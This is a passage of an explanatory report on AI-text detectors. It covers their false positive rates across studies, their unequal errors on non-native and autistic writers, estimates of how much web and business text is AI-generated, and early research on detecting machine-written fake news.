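A detector's score can come from a classifier, a program that engineers train on many texts by people and many by AI models until it can tell them apart. Epoch AI, a research group that has tested several detectors, describes the commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai as classifiers of this kind. A classifier learns whatever differences separate the two sets of examples, which can include habits of style that have little to do with whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

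The other common way is to measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, the average surprise is

entropy = −(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity, the more familiar measure, is e raised to this number. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. AI text usually has low perplexity, but so does some human writing. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports an average entropy of 3.30 for Czech news, fiction and non-fiction written by people, and 2.14 for GPT-4o's imitations. Wikipedia articles written by people averaged 2.40. A threshold halfway between 3.30 and 2.14 would therefore flag most of the human Wikipedia articles.

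Some tools try to correct for this. Binoculars, a free tool, compares a text's perplexity with how unexpected one model's predictions are under another model. GPTZero, a commercial product, also measures how much perplexity varies across the text.

### Comments from 2019

Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on comments from Reddit and from the YouTube channels of three American news networks. They presented the work at the social media conference ICWSM as *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*. They reasoned that a comment posted before OpenAI released GPT-2 was almost certainly written by a person. Their stated cutoff is 1 January 2019, but their tables include comments from 2019, the year GPT-2 came out. A few of the 2019 comments could be machine-made, but surely not enough to matter here.

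The researchers trained two of the detectors, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster, themselves. RAIDAR has a language model rewrite a text and counts the changes, because models tend to change machine-made text less. Ghostbuster feeds word probabilities from weaker models into a classifier. The researchers tuned both to flag 1% of the human texts in their own test data. They used Binoculars and RADAR as supplied. RADAR is a classifier that its developers trained against a paraphrasing program meant to fool it. The researchers kept only comments of more than 50 tokens, since the detectors did even worse on shorter ones.

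The table gives the percentage of 2019 comments flagged, with 95% confidence margins. Every flag counts as an error.

| Source of comments | RAIDAR | Ghostbuster | Binoculars | RADAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| r/Democrat | 17.9 ± 3.4 | 13.3 ± 2.9 | 15.2 ± 3.0 | 62.5 ± 3.9 |
| r/Republicans | 11.2 ± 2.9 | 18.1 ± 3.3 | 14.6 ± 2.9 | 40.0 ± 4.2 |
| r/Blackpeopletwitter | 8.7 ± 2.4 | 12.5 ± 2.8 | 21.4 ± 3.8 | 72.9 ± 3.8 |
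| CNN | 13.9 ± 2.3 | 17.3 ± 2.4 | – | 66.0 ± 3.8 |
| MSNBC | 16.9 ± 4.7 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | – | 69.2 ± 4.1 |
| Fox News | 14.8 ± 1.5 | 18.6 ± 1.7 | – | 65.6 ± 3.3 |
| CNN, LGBTQ+ topics | 21.2 ± 3.1 | 28.2 ± 3.3 | 25.0 ± 3.1 | 70.3 ± 3.5 |
| MSNBC, LGBTQ+ topics | 19.2 ± 2.9 | 29.7 ± 3.4 | 23.9 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 3.6 |
| Fox News, LGBTQ+ topics | 18.8 ± 2.8 | 26.8 ± 3.1 | 24.2 ± 3.0 | 69.3 ± 3.4 |

Outside the LGBTQ+ sample, the two detectors tuned to 1% flagged between 9% and 21% of comments. RADAR flagged between 40% and 73%, which makes it useless for this purpose. One of the human comments misclassified as AI was an all-capitals rant about crimes and bribes.

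Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors are slightly more likely to flag liberal discussion than conservative discussion, but only some of their figures support this. On Reddit, RADAR flagged Democrats' comments far more often than Republicans', and RAIDAR did so by about 7 points, which is also more than chance would easily explain. But Binoculars flagged the two groups at almost the same rate, and Ghostbuster flagged Republicans more often, though its two intervals overlap a little. On YouTube, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged CNN's commenters, whom the researchers count as liberal, slightly less often than Fox's. The only clear gap on YouTube, Ghostbuster's between MSNBC and Fox, was under 3 points.

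The result for r/Blackpeopletwitter also depends on the tool. RADAR and Binoculars flagged its comments more often than those from either political subreddit, while RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged its comments least often. A platform could therefore treat this community better or worse than others just by changing detectors. The audit groups comments by forum, so it can't show how often each tool flags Black writers.

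The most consistent pattern is in comments on LGBTQ+ topics, which RAIDAR, Ghostbuster and RADAR all flagged more often than comments on the same channel overall. Ghostbuster's gaps are 8 to 11 percentage points, well outside the margins of error. RADAR's gaps are small and could be due to chance, and RAIDAR's is clear only for CNN. The sample is small (1,651 comments from 2019 and 2024), and the comments were not necessarily written by LGBTQ+ people.

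The researchers also tried to improve RAIDAR by retraining it on its mistakes. They took the old comments it had flagged most confidently, labelled them as human, added them to the training data and repeated the process. Errors fell from 14.8% to 9.3% on Fox comments but only from 16.9% to 15.3% on MSNBC comments.

Binoculars flagged slightly fewer Reddit comments from 2024 than from 2019, although ChatGPT was released in between. With error rates this high, the raw number of flags is a poor measure of how much AI text a site contains, and prevalence estimates have to correct for those errors.

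### The Chicago test of commercial detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago tested the kind of detector an editor is more likely to buy. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, about half of them from novels, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. With the threshold at the midpoint of each detector's scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, OriginalityAI 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. An open RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output flagged 95%.

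Jabarian and Imas also chose a separate threshold for each detector and genre to get the largest gap between the share of AI passages caught and the share of human passages flagged. These thresholds gave the following false positive rates.

| Genre | Average words, human text | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novels | 967 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 53% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 69% |
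| News | 460 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 78% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 65% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 52% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 31% |

The commercial products made most of their mistakes on short reviews. On restaurant review passages under 50 words, Pangram's error rate reached 2.5% and GPTZero's reached 3.3%. OriginalityAI did not score some passages that short.

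These thresholds make the detectors look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the researchers fitted them to the same passages they used for testing. Pangram's ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, and a moderator can't find such thresholds without labelled text. A forum with an archive from before 2019 already has the human-written half of what it needs. It can run a detector on those posts and raise the threshold until the detector flags a tolerable share of them. Jabarian and Imas recommend something similar, which they call a policy cap. The user first sets the highest acceptable false positive rate, then compares how much AI text each detector misses.

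A low false positive rate does not by itself show that a detector works, since a detector that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. At the midpoint threshold, OriginalityAI missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, one of the four models, while Pangram missed 2% and GPTZero missed 3%.

Epoch AI later tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 4%, mostly fiction, and its error rate on fiction was about one in ten.

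Making no errors on 1,992 independent passages is impressive, but a detector's true error rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at the 95% confidence level. The blogger ararubyan, in *The Slop Janitor Cometh*, cites Pangram's own figure of one error in 10,000, or 0.01%. Confirming that rate would take about 30,000 human passages without an error, all similar to the text the detector will screen.

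### Why the results are so far apart

The ICWSM audit and the Chicago study tested different detectors. Pangram's results on short reviews are the closest evidence of how often it would flag old Reddit comments, and they suggest a rate of perhaps 1% or 2%, though neither study ran it on political arguments. The audit's high error rates come from academic tools, so they don't establish that Pangram would flag 15% of those comments, and Pangram's record on novels and résumés doesn't establish that it would flag none.

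Text length explains part of the gap. A detector averages its evidence over the whole text, so a few odd phrases matter more in a 50-word comment than in a chapter. Genre also matters. The 1% target for RAIDAR and Ghostbuster held on the kinds of text their developers had collected but failed on angry comments under news videos. Medical researchers found the same problem with convenient controls.

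The false-positive rate of Binoculars, an AI-text detector, has varied widely between tests. Its developers reported a rate of 0.01%. Mozilla ran it on 990,000 human texts from another collection and got 0.7%, or 0.4% after cutting the texts to the length at which the method works best. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, got 0.0% on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT. Dutta and colleagues got 15% to 21% on text from Reddit.

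The differences are even harder to explain for RoBERTa classifiers trained on GPT-2 output. One flagged 95% of the human-written passages tested in Chicago, and another flagged 93% of the manuscripts that Park and colleagues tested. But OpenAI's version flagged 1.7% of about 60,000 Reddit posts in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026). Genre and length seem unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The teams may have used different versions of the software, or read its score in opposite directions, but none of the papers settles this.

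Old public text can also bias a test. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model. A detector that measures predictability may therefore flag a well-known old text more readily than a new one. A trained classifier could have the opposite bias. The Chicago passages came from public collections, and if a company had already trained its classifier on some of them as examples of human writing, the test would overstate the classifier's accuracy.

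### From percentages to people

Suppose a site receives a million comments that people wrote themselves, plus 50,000 that are machine-made, and its detector catches 95% of the latter.

| False positive rate | Human comments wrongly flagged | Share of all flagged comments that are machine-made |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | 150,000 | 24% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 83% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99.8% |

The first rate is typical of the audit, the second is the target its researchers tuned for, and the third is Pangram's own figure. If each person writes one comment, the middle column also gives the number of people affected. If errors were random, someone who writes 50 comments a year would have a 39% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that year at a 1% error rate, and a 0.5% chance at a 0.01% rate. Errors probably aren't random, because a writer whose style resembles AI text will set off the detector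 repeatedly. Fewer people would then be affected, but a moderator who sees five flags on one account will be more confident in the wrong conclusion.

In the million-message example with honest AI use at 2%, a false positive rate of 15% would also cut the flag's likelihood ratio for bad intent from 20 to about 3.

### Non-native and autistic writers

The best-known evidence of unequal error rates comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays as AI-written and 5.1% of the American students' essays, according to Al Ali and colleagues. Vocabulary seems to have been part of the cause. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which restates the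 work, reports that the detectors flagged far fewer of the Chinese students' essays after ChatGPT had enriched their word choices.

Those figures are for detectors from 2023. Al Ali and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It flagged 23.1% of the Chinese students' essays and none of the Americans', a large improvement that still leaves a large gap. They found no systematic bias in Czech, where Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of those by native schoolchildren. Learners of Czech use a limited vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable, but they also make many mistakes with the language's complicated word endings, which makes their text less predictable. The second effect was stronger in the Czech essays.

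Chinese exam-takers and American eighth-graders differ in age, topic and task as well as language background. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing manuscripts before and after a native speaker edited them. The 13 detectors they tried had false-positive rates ranging from zero to 100% on the originals, which were written before ChatGPT. Editing lowered the rate of one classifier, MAGE, from 17% to 8%, but raised the rate of Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on how predictable the text is, from 25% to 32%. Paying for help with English may therefore make a researcher's manuscript more or less likely to be flagged, depending on the detector. The study included no originals by native speakers, so it can't measure a gap between native and non-native speakers. It also applied the same threshold to every detector, which may explain some of the extreme rates.

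Autistic writers have reported false accusations too. Chambers and Kelley found that the OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of posts from subreddits for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general ones. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. But the researchers inferred who was autistic from the subreddit, tested only one old detector, and included posts as late as 2024, some of which may have been AI-generated.

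### Mixed and rewritten text

All these tests use text that is entirely human or entirely machine-made. Many people now write a draft and ask a model to fix the grammar, or edit a draft that the model wrote. A human draft with corrected grammar isn't machine authorship, and whether an edited model draft is depends on how much the person changed. A detector result of "40% AI" doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't show whether the ideas came from the person.

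Detectors are also less accurate on mixed text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes tests on documents that people and a model wrote together, in which detectors did poorly when the segments were short, authorship alternated often, or people had edited the model's sentences. Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays with varying amounts of AI text through Turnitin, a program that many universities use. The results, reported in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), suggest that such tools may overstate light AI use and understate heavy use. Such errors could lead a screener to penalize someone for an AI grammar check and miss text that AI mostly wrote. Pangram did better in a study that NPR describes, correctly identifying AI use in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and AI text.

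Rewriting mainly affects how much AI text a detector catches. When Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages through a commercial service that disguises them, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. In Epoch AI's test, all three products caught almost all the text that models wrote from a simple prompt. They missed 10% to 18% of the text in which a model imitated a particular author, and about a quarter or more of the imitated scientific writing.

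People who expect a penalty for using AI have the most reason to disguise their text. A student who openly used AI to tidy an essay has less reason to disguise it, so the AI use is easier to detect. Detectors may therefore flag honest users more often than scammers, which would make a flag weaker evidence of bad intent.

### Writers who were accused

In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from her own 2019 book about AI, and one detector rated a passage as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. The book's date showed that the detector was wrong, but accused writers rarely have such proof, and the date can't clear text written today. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, describes a reader who accused him of using AI in one section of a post about a year old. Pangram marked the section as entirely AI-written, with high confidence, and deBoer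 got the same result when he checked. He says he never uses AI to write or edit. Even if he is right, the case is little evidence of how often Pangram errs, because people don't publicise the many passages it correctly clears.

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that a prospective client had rejected her sample after several detectors flagged it. McGraw said she had written it all herself. The client confirmed the screening but said she had chosen another writer for experience and fit. McGraw was paid for the sample but believes she lost the larger job because of the flags. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) reports a similar dispute at a school in Maryland. A student named Ostovitz denied using AI and asked her teacher to try another detector. The teacher lowered her grade and later told Ostovitz's mother that they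 had never seen the message.

Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told NPR that its detector can make mistakes, particularly on short texts. That fits the Chicago results and is a serious limitation for anyone screening comments. The Authors Guild warned in May 2026 that an author can lose a contract and a reputation because of a false positive, and that readers lose trust when publishers publish AI work without detecting it.

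Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, had to close submissions temporarily in 2023 because of a flood of AI stories. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He would still keep any suspicion out of the reply: "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." A rejected writer can send the story elsewhere, but an accusation may follow them. McGraw has since given up em dashes and now leaves out some commas, hoping the inconsistency will make her prose look human.

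## Web pages and business writing: how common machine-made text is

The million-message example assumed a legitimate-use rate, b, of 2%, 25% or 60%. Research teams have measured a related figure, the share of all web pages or business documents that contain AI text. About a quarter of pages on the open web contained it in August 2026.

### Five million web pages

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026), drew its pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. The study used all 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026 and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. This removed login screens and menus, but also most individual posts, comments and reviews, so the results don't describe social media.

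The researchers sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high for a domain when many other well-linked domains link to it. For each crawl they took all of the roughly 900 domains in the top tier and a random sample from each of the others, then picked pages at random within each domain. They used tiers because a simple random sample would have included very few pages from the best-known sites. They weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to how common it actually was. They analysed 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains in total.

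The researchers ran two detectors, each set to flag 1% of the human text in a standard test collection. Open Pangram, a free detector related to the commercial Pangram product, scored every page, and Binoculars scored the pages containing English.

The researchers measured how often the detectors erred on real web pages by using the 30 crawls from before January 2022 as controls. They could treat nearly every flag on these pages as a mistake, as in Stack Exchange's test of old posts. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only control pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered the detector. To rule out early AI text, the researchers ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 control pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

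The researchers used collections of text known to come from AI models to measure how much AI text a detector misses, which old pages can't show. Open Pangram had trained on one of these collections. Leaving that collection out lowered the detector's sensitivity to fully AI-generated English from 90% to about 73%. In other languages, its sensitivity was 36%.

### From flagged pages to AI pages

Visokay and colleagues corrected the flagged share for wrong flags and missed AI pages with a statistical model that let the error rates vary with the kind of page. A simpler version, the Rogan–Gladen correction, needs only three numbers. It starts from the two ways in which a page can get a flag:

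flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 26% of pages, the true share containing AI text is (0.26 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.88, or 27.3%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, 273 would contain AI text, and the detector would flag about 245 of them. It would also flag about 15 of the 727 pages that people wrote, for a total of 260. The true share is higher than the flagged share because the detector misses about 27 AI pages and wrongly flags only about 15 human ones.

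With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when 16.7% of pages contain AI text. Below that, the flagged share is too high and has to be corrected downward. If no page contained AI text, the detector would still flag 2% of them.

The corrected figure is only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate it. With a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 95.5%, roughly what Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English pages, the same 26% would correct to 31.4%. If a detector is barely better than chance, the denominator is close to zero and the result is meaningless.

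Sensitivity can also fall unnoticed as people switch to newer models. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of websites whose text is mostly AI-written, used Binoculars, which worked well on test sites built with the website service Wix in 2025. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, the study's method recognised none of 67 new test sites. It also missed every test site generated with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. In the worked example, if sensitivity dropped from 90% to 60% while the flagged share stayed at 26%, the true share would have risen to 41%, but a researcher who didn't recalibrate would report that AI use had levelled off.

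### What the crawls found

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 23.6% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The reported margin of 22.9% to 24.4% is narrower than the real uncertainty. Nobody knows for certain which recent pages people wrote, so a rise in flags could mean either more AI text or a detector that now errs more often. The researchers assumed that each detector's error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Variants of the model that kept this assumption mostly gave 22% to 24%. A version with no change in error rates gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false positive rate keep drifting, the final figure ranged from 9% to 22%.

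The estimate also depends heavily on one detector. Of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13%, and the fitted model treats Binoculars as nearly useless on web pages. One likely reason is the trouble with newer models that He and Govindan reported.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, got a much lower figure with the same free detector. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) flagged 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues put English-only pages at 32.8% a month later. Detector error explains little of the gap. According to the methodology published with the essay, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If that is the false positive rate and the sensitivity is 73%, the corrected figure is 12.5%.

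Most of the difference probably comes from which pages each team counted. Pew didn't require pages to have at least 500 characters of main text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of pages if they had counted all English ones. That is still above Pew's figure, so something else must differ too, perhaps the threshold for flagging a page.

The two studies do agree on which parts of the web use AI most.

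| Type of domain | Flagged by Pew, English pages, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues' estimate, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Some of the gap between .com and .gov exists because .com sites have a different mix of languages, page lengths and PageRank tiers. When Visokay and colleagues gave every type of domain the same mix, the .com estimate fell to 26.4% and the .gov estimate rose to 7.5%.

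Machine-made text was also steadily more common on less central sites. Its prevalence was 11.6% in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, and 27.5% in the least central, which includes the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two least central tiers hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the growth in machine-made text since December 2021.

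By language, the estimates were 32.8% for English-only pages, 20.2% for pages that mix English with another language, and 17.0% for pages with no English. The last estimate is the least certain because only Open Pangram scored those pages, and it caught 36% of non-English AI text in a test that used output from models of about 2023. Other versions of the analysis put the no-English estimate between 13% and 22%, but the English-only estimate stayed much higher in all of them.

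### New pages contain more of it

A crawl includes pages written before ChatGPT existed. Screeners mostly deal with new material, so the share of AI text among new pages is more relevant to them, and it is higher. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of the pages in their July 2026 sample that were dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a date, and those may not be typical. But *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar share for English pages newly captured by the Internet Archive. By mid-2025, a commercial version of Pangram classified about 35% of them as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

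He and Govindan classified whole sites by scoring 15 pages from each and judging the scores together, which brought the false positive rate down to 0.12%. By this method, 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl first captured between January and July 2026 were mostly AI-written. The true figure must be higher, since the method misses text from the newest models.

### Press releases, complaints and the United Nations

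Business writing had reached similar levels two years earlier. Weixin Liang, James Zou of Stanford University and others studied documents from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimated that by the end of that period, AI had generated or modified about 18% of the text in consumers' complaints about financial companies, up to 24% in corporate press releases and about 14% in United Nations press releases. Cell Press' announcement of the study, *AI wrote nearly a quarter of corporate press releases in 2024*, gives an average of 17% across the kinds of writing covered.

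The team didn't try to decide which documents came from AI. They compared word frequencies in the whole collection with those in human text and in AI text, treating the collection as a mixture:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

Here α is the share of text that AI wrote or changed. Suppose a word appears 10 times per million words in human text and 110 times in AI text. If it appears 34 times per million in this year's press releases, α is (34 − 10) / (110 − 10), or 24%. The real calculation combines many words. The result is only an overall share, so it is no basis for accusing a particular writer or for a moderator's decision about a particular post.

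In these documents, AI use jumped after ChatGPT's release and then levelled off during 2024. Either most writers willing to use AI had already adopted it, or newer models' text had become harder to distinguish from human writing. On the web, growth sped up again in 2025, which makes the first explanation unlikely there, though press offices may behave differently from websites.

### Who would get flagged

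Small and new organisations stand out in several of these studies. In job advertisements, Liang and colleagues found AI text in just under 10% of the writing from small firms, and in more of the writing from younger ones. Complaints from areas where fewer people had degrees contained slightly more AI text than those from elsewhere. The mostly AI-written sites in He and Govindan's crawl sample included many ordinary businesses, such as plumbers, heating contractors and mental-health clinics. These sites often had little more than a description of services and an appointment form. Businesses serving emerging markets were also common, including some with Pakistani and Philippine addresses.

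Even an error-free detector would therefore flag pages in the bottom PageRank tier 2.4 times as often as pages in the top tier. Some of that difference may reflect spam, which few reputable sites link to. But a small business, such as a dog-walking service, also has few links and may use AI because it has no copywriter. A screener who already distrusts obscure senders and treats an AI flag as separate evidence would count much of the same obscurity twice.

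Detector errors make this worse for some groups, such as owners of bilingual pages. Open Pangram did badly on the bilingual control pages, though Binoculars flagged only 2.8% of them.

The Pakistani sites also make it a little more plausible that heavier use of ChatGPT contributed to Stack Overflow's many suspensions in Pakistan, though business websites are weak evidence of how much programmers use it.

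### Why prevalence is not b

All these figures mix legitimate and malicious material, while b covers only the legitimate part. If q is the share of all items that are machine-made, then

q = πm + (1 − π)b, and so b = (q − πm) / (1 − π)

In the table, q is fixed at 24%, while π and m vary. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for a perfect detector.

| Malicious share of items (π) | Machine-made share of malicious items (m) | Machine-made share of legitimate items (b) | Likelihood ratio (m/b) |
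|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 50% | 23.7% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 90% | 23.3% | 3.9 |
| 20% | 50% | 17.5% | 2.9 |
| 20% | 90% | 7.5% | 12 |

Where abuse is rare, the prevalence of machine-made text is a good estimate of b. If π is 1%, b must be between 23.2% and 24.2%, however much machine-made text malicious senders produce. If π is 20%, b could be anywhere from 5% to 30%. The United Nations press office presumably sends no fraudulent releases, so the 14% estimated for its releases can serve as b there, at least when b is measured as a share of text. Prevalence is probably also a good estimate for corporate press releases, but not for email, where spam is common.

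Nobody has measured π for the web as a whole, and its value would depend on what counts as bad intent. In a study by He and Govindan, 79.6% of mostly AI-written sites had a clear financial motive, such as advertising or a service for sale, compared with 59.9% of the others. These figures don't measure bad intent, because an ordinary plumber's site also has a financial motive.

Some of the other sites they found look worse. One group of 18 sites on subjects such as recipes and home life shared one advertising account and held more than 290,000 posts. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another 32 sites, identical in design, carried no advertising but linked to members of a Russian network that sells links to sites wanting a higher search ranking. Eighteen sites like those in the first group, perhaps with one owner, can add as many AI pages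 to the web as tens of thousands of small businesses, so it matters whether a study counts pages or publishers.

The reuse of abandoned web addresses is another hint of abuse. He and Govindan looked at sites that turned up in Bing searches in 2025 and had existed in some form before 2023. Of the mostly AI-written sites, 33% were on addresses that had previously been unused or inactive, compared with about 6% of the rest. HackySackGame.com, for example, had been an empty holding page but now offered advice on injuries. Buying an old address isn't proof of bad intent either, but it gives a screener information about the owner that isn't in the text.

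Dolezal and colleagues tested whether false claims became more common as AI text spread, as they should have if AI text were mostly used to publish falsehoods. They had 50 people check factual claims from sites captured in each of 33 months. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more false claims (the correlation was −0.19). The test is weak because it compares months rather than AI and human pages, and because spam sites can publish accurate text, such as a recipe.

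The web figures also count AI-edited pages together with fully generated ones. If b means the share of legitimate items that AI wholly or largely wrote, it must be lower than these figures suggest. But many detectors don't make that distinction. Open Pangram flagged 94% of a set of essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model, and Binoculars flagged 34%.

A forum can estimate how often its AI detector would wrongly mark people as having bad intent by running it on recent posts from members it has known for years. The share of posts flagged is the false positive rate for those members, whether the cause is AI drafting, AI editing or a detector error. The rate may be higher among newcomers, who have had less practice writing for the forum and may use AI more.

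## Fake news detection: when machine-written was taken to mean false

Some researchers who built early detectors for AI-written fake news labelled every machine-written article false and every human-written article true. A detector trained on such data learns to recognise machine authorship, but its accuracy can be mistaken for accuracy at spotting falsehood. The mistake became visible when other researchers added true machine-written articles. All these studies test whether a text is true, which is only a stand-in for intent.

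### Grover

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built a language model called Grover to find out what a propagandist could do with one. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. Grover can write an article from a headline, an outlet and a date, and can make up an author too. Paid raters gave articles from propaganda websites an average of 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and 2.42 after Grover had rewritten them.

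The researchers then turned Grover into a detector. They collected human-written articles from April 2019 and had Grover write others from the headlines and details of real articles published that month. After training on 5,000 of each kind, the detector told them apart with 92% accuracy, while the best existing alternative reached 73%. The labels were "human" and "machine", and nobody checked whether the generated articles were false.

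In the symbols used earlier, this benchmark set m at 100% and b at zero, so a test of authorship was also a test of falsehood. The two values were not realistic together. Zellers and colleagues believed that people still wrote most online disinformation by hand, so the value of m described a future in which liars had adopted AI, while the value of b described honest publishers in the present.

Zellers and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that machines can also write true news, and that their own data contained financial stories produced from templates. They added that the detectors relied on statistical patterns in the wording, not on evidence. Even so, they suggested that platforms scan news articles much as YouTube scans uploads for pornography, with people checking the results in case the software flagged real news.

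### True and false answers from the same model

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when honest writers use the same language model as liars. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, can help catch human liars because people tend to write differently when they deceive. A language model's style doesn't depend on whether its sentences are true, so the researchers expected stylometry to fail.

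They retrained Grover's largest detector for each task. It distinguished machine-written from human-written text with 94% accuracy on whole articles and 95% on New York Times articles that a model had extended, even when the model had added only one sentence.

To test for truth, the researchers took CNN articles and questions about them, and had Grover end each article with a one-sentence answer. Annotators discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and marked the rest true or false. The researchers then deleted the sentence in the article that gave the right answer. One article reported that Argentina's president, Cristina Fernandez, was open to dialogue with protesting farmers. When asked who had appealed for dialogue, Grover named one of her opponents. Grover wrote all the answers, and the set-up assumes that a responsible writer would keep the true ones and a liar the false ones.

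The detector separated true answers from false ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of that accuracy came from a difference in length. False answers tended to be longer because an answer counted as false if any part of it was false, and a classifier that used only length scored 56%. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

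The researchers also ran the same question-and-answer test with human-written text as the true answers, and accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. This is a fairer comparison than 95% against 71% because the format stays the same, and it suggests that leaving out honest AI use raises accuracy by about 12 points. Schuster and colleagues argue that a benchmark with no legitimate AI use can therefore overstate how well a detector will find misinformation once honest and dishonest writers both use language models.

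Another test changed negations in New York Times articles to reverse the meaning of statements. The researchers deleted some uses of "not" or "no" and inserted the same number elsewhere, where a language model rated a negation as likely. In one article, a senator who had insisted that something was federal law now insisted that it was not. The detector's accuracy was 53% with two such changes, hardly better than chance, and 65% with ten. People had written almost every word of these articles, so even a perfect test of machine authorship would not have flagged them. Some of the altered articles may not have been false, though. Among those that human judges had mistaken for real, the researchers found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of cases.

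True and false items were about equally common in both tests, so dividing the share of flags that were correct by the share that were wrong gives the flag's likelihood ratio for falsehood. The ratio is 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6, for the CNN answers and about 1.1 for the articles with two changes. If one answer in a hundred were false, a flag with a ratio of 2.6 would raise the probability of falsehood from 1% to only about 2.5%.

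Two volunteers judged about 100 of the CNN answers. Their F1 scores combine sensitivity and positive predictive value in one figure between 0 and 1. The volunteer who saw only the text scored 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. The other, who could consult outside sources, scored 0.84. One person in each condition is too few to show how much outside sources help in general, but they should help, because the text alone doesn't show who had called for dialogue once the relevant sentence is gone.

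### True stories that detectors called fake

After ChatGPT's release, researchers could repeat the comparison with more convincing text. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) started from celebrity and political stories already labelled true or false. They gave ChatGPT the headline and description of a false story and told it to fabricate an article. They had ChatGPT paraphrase true stories to get true machine-written articles.

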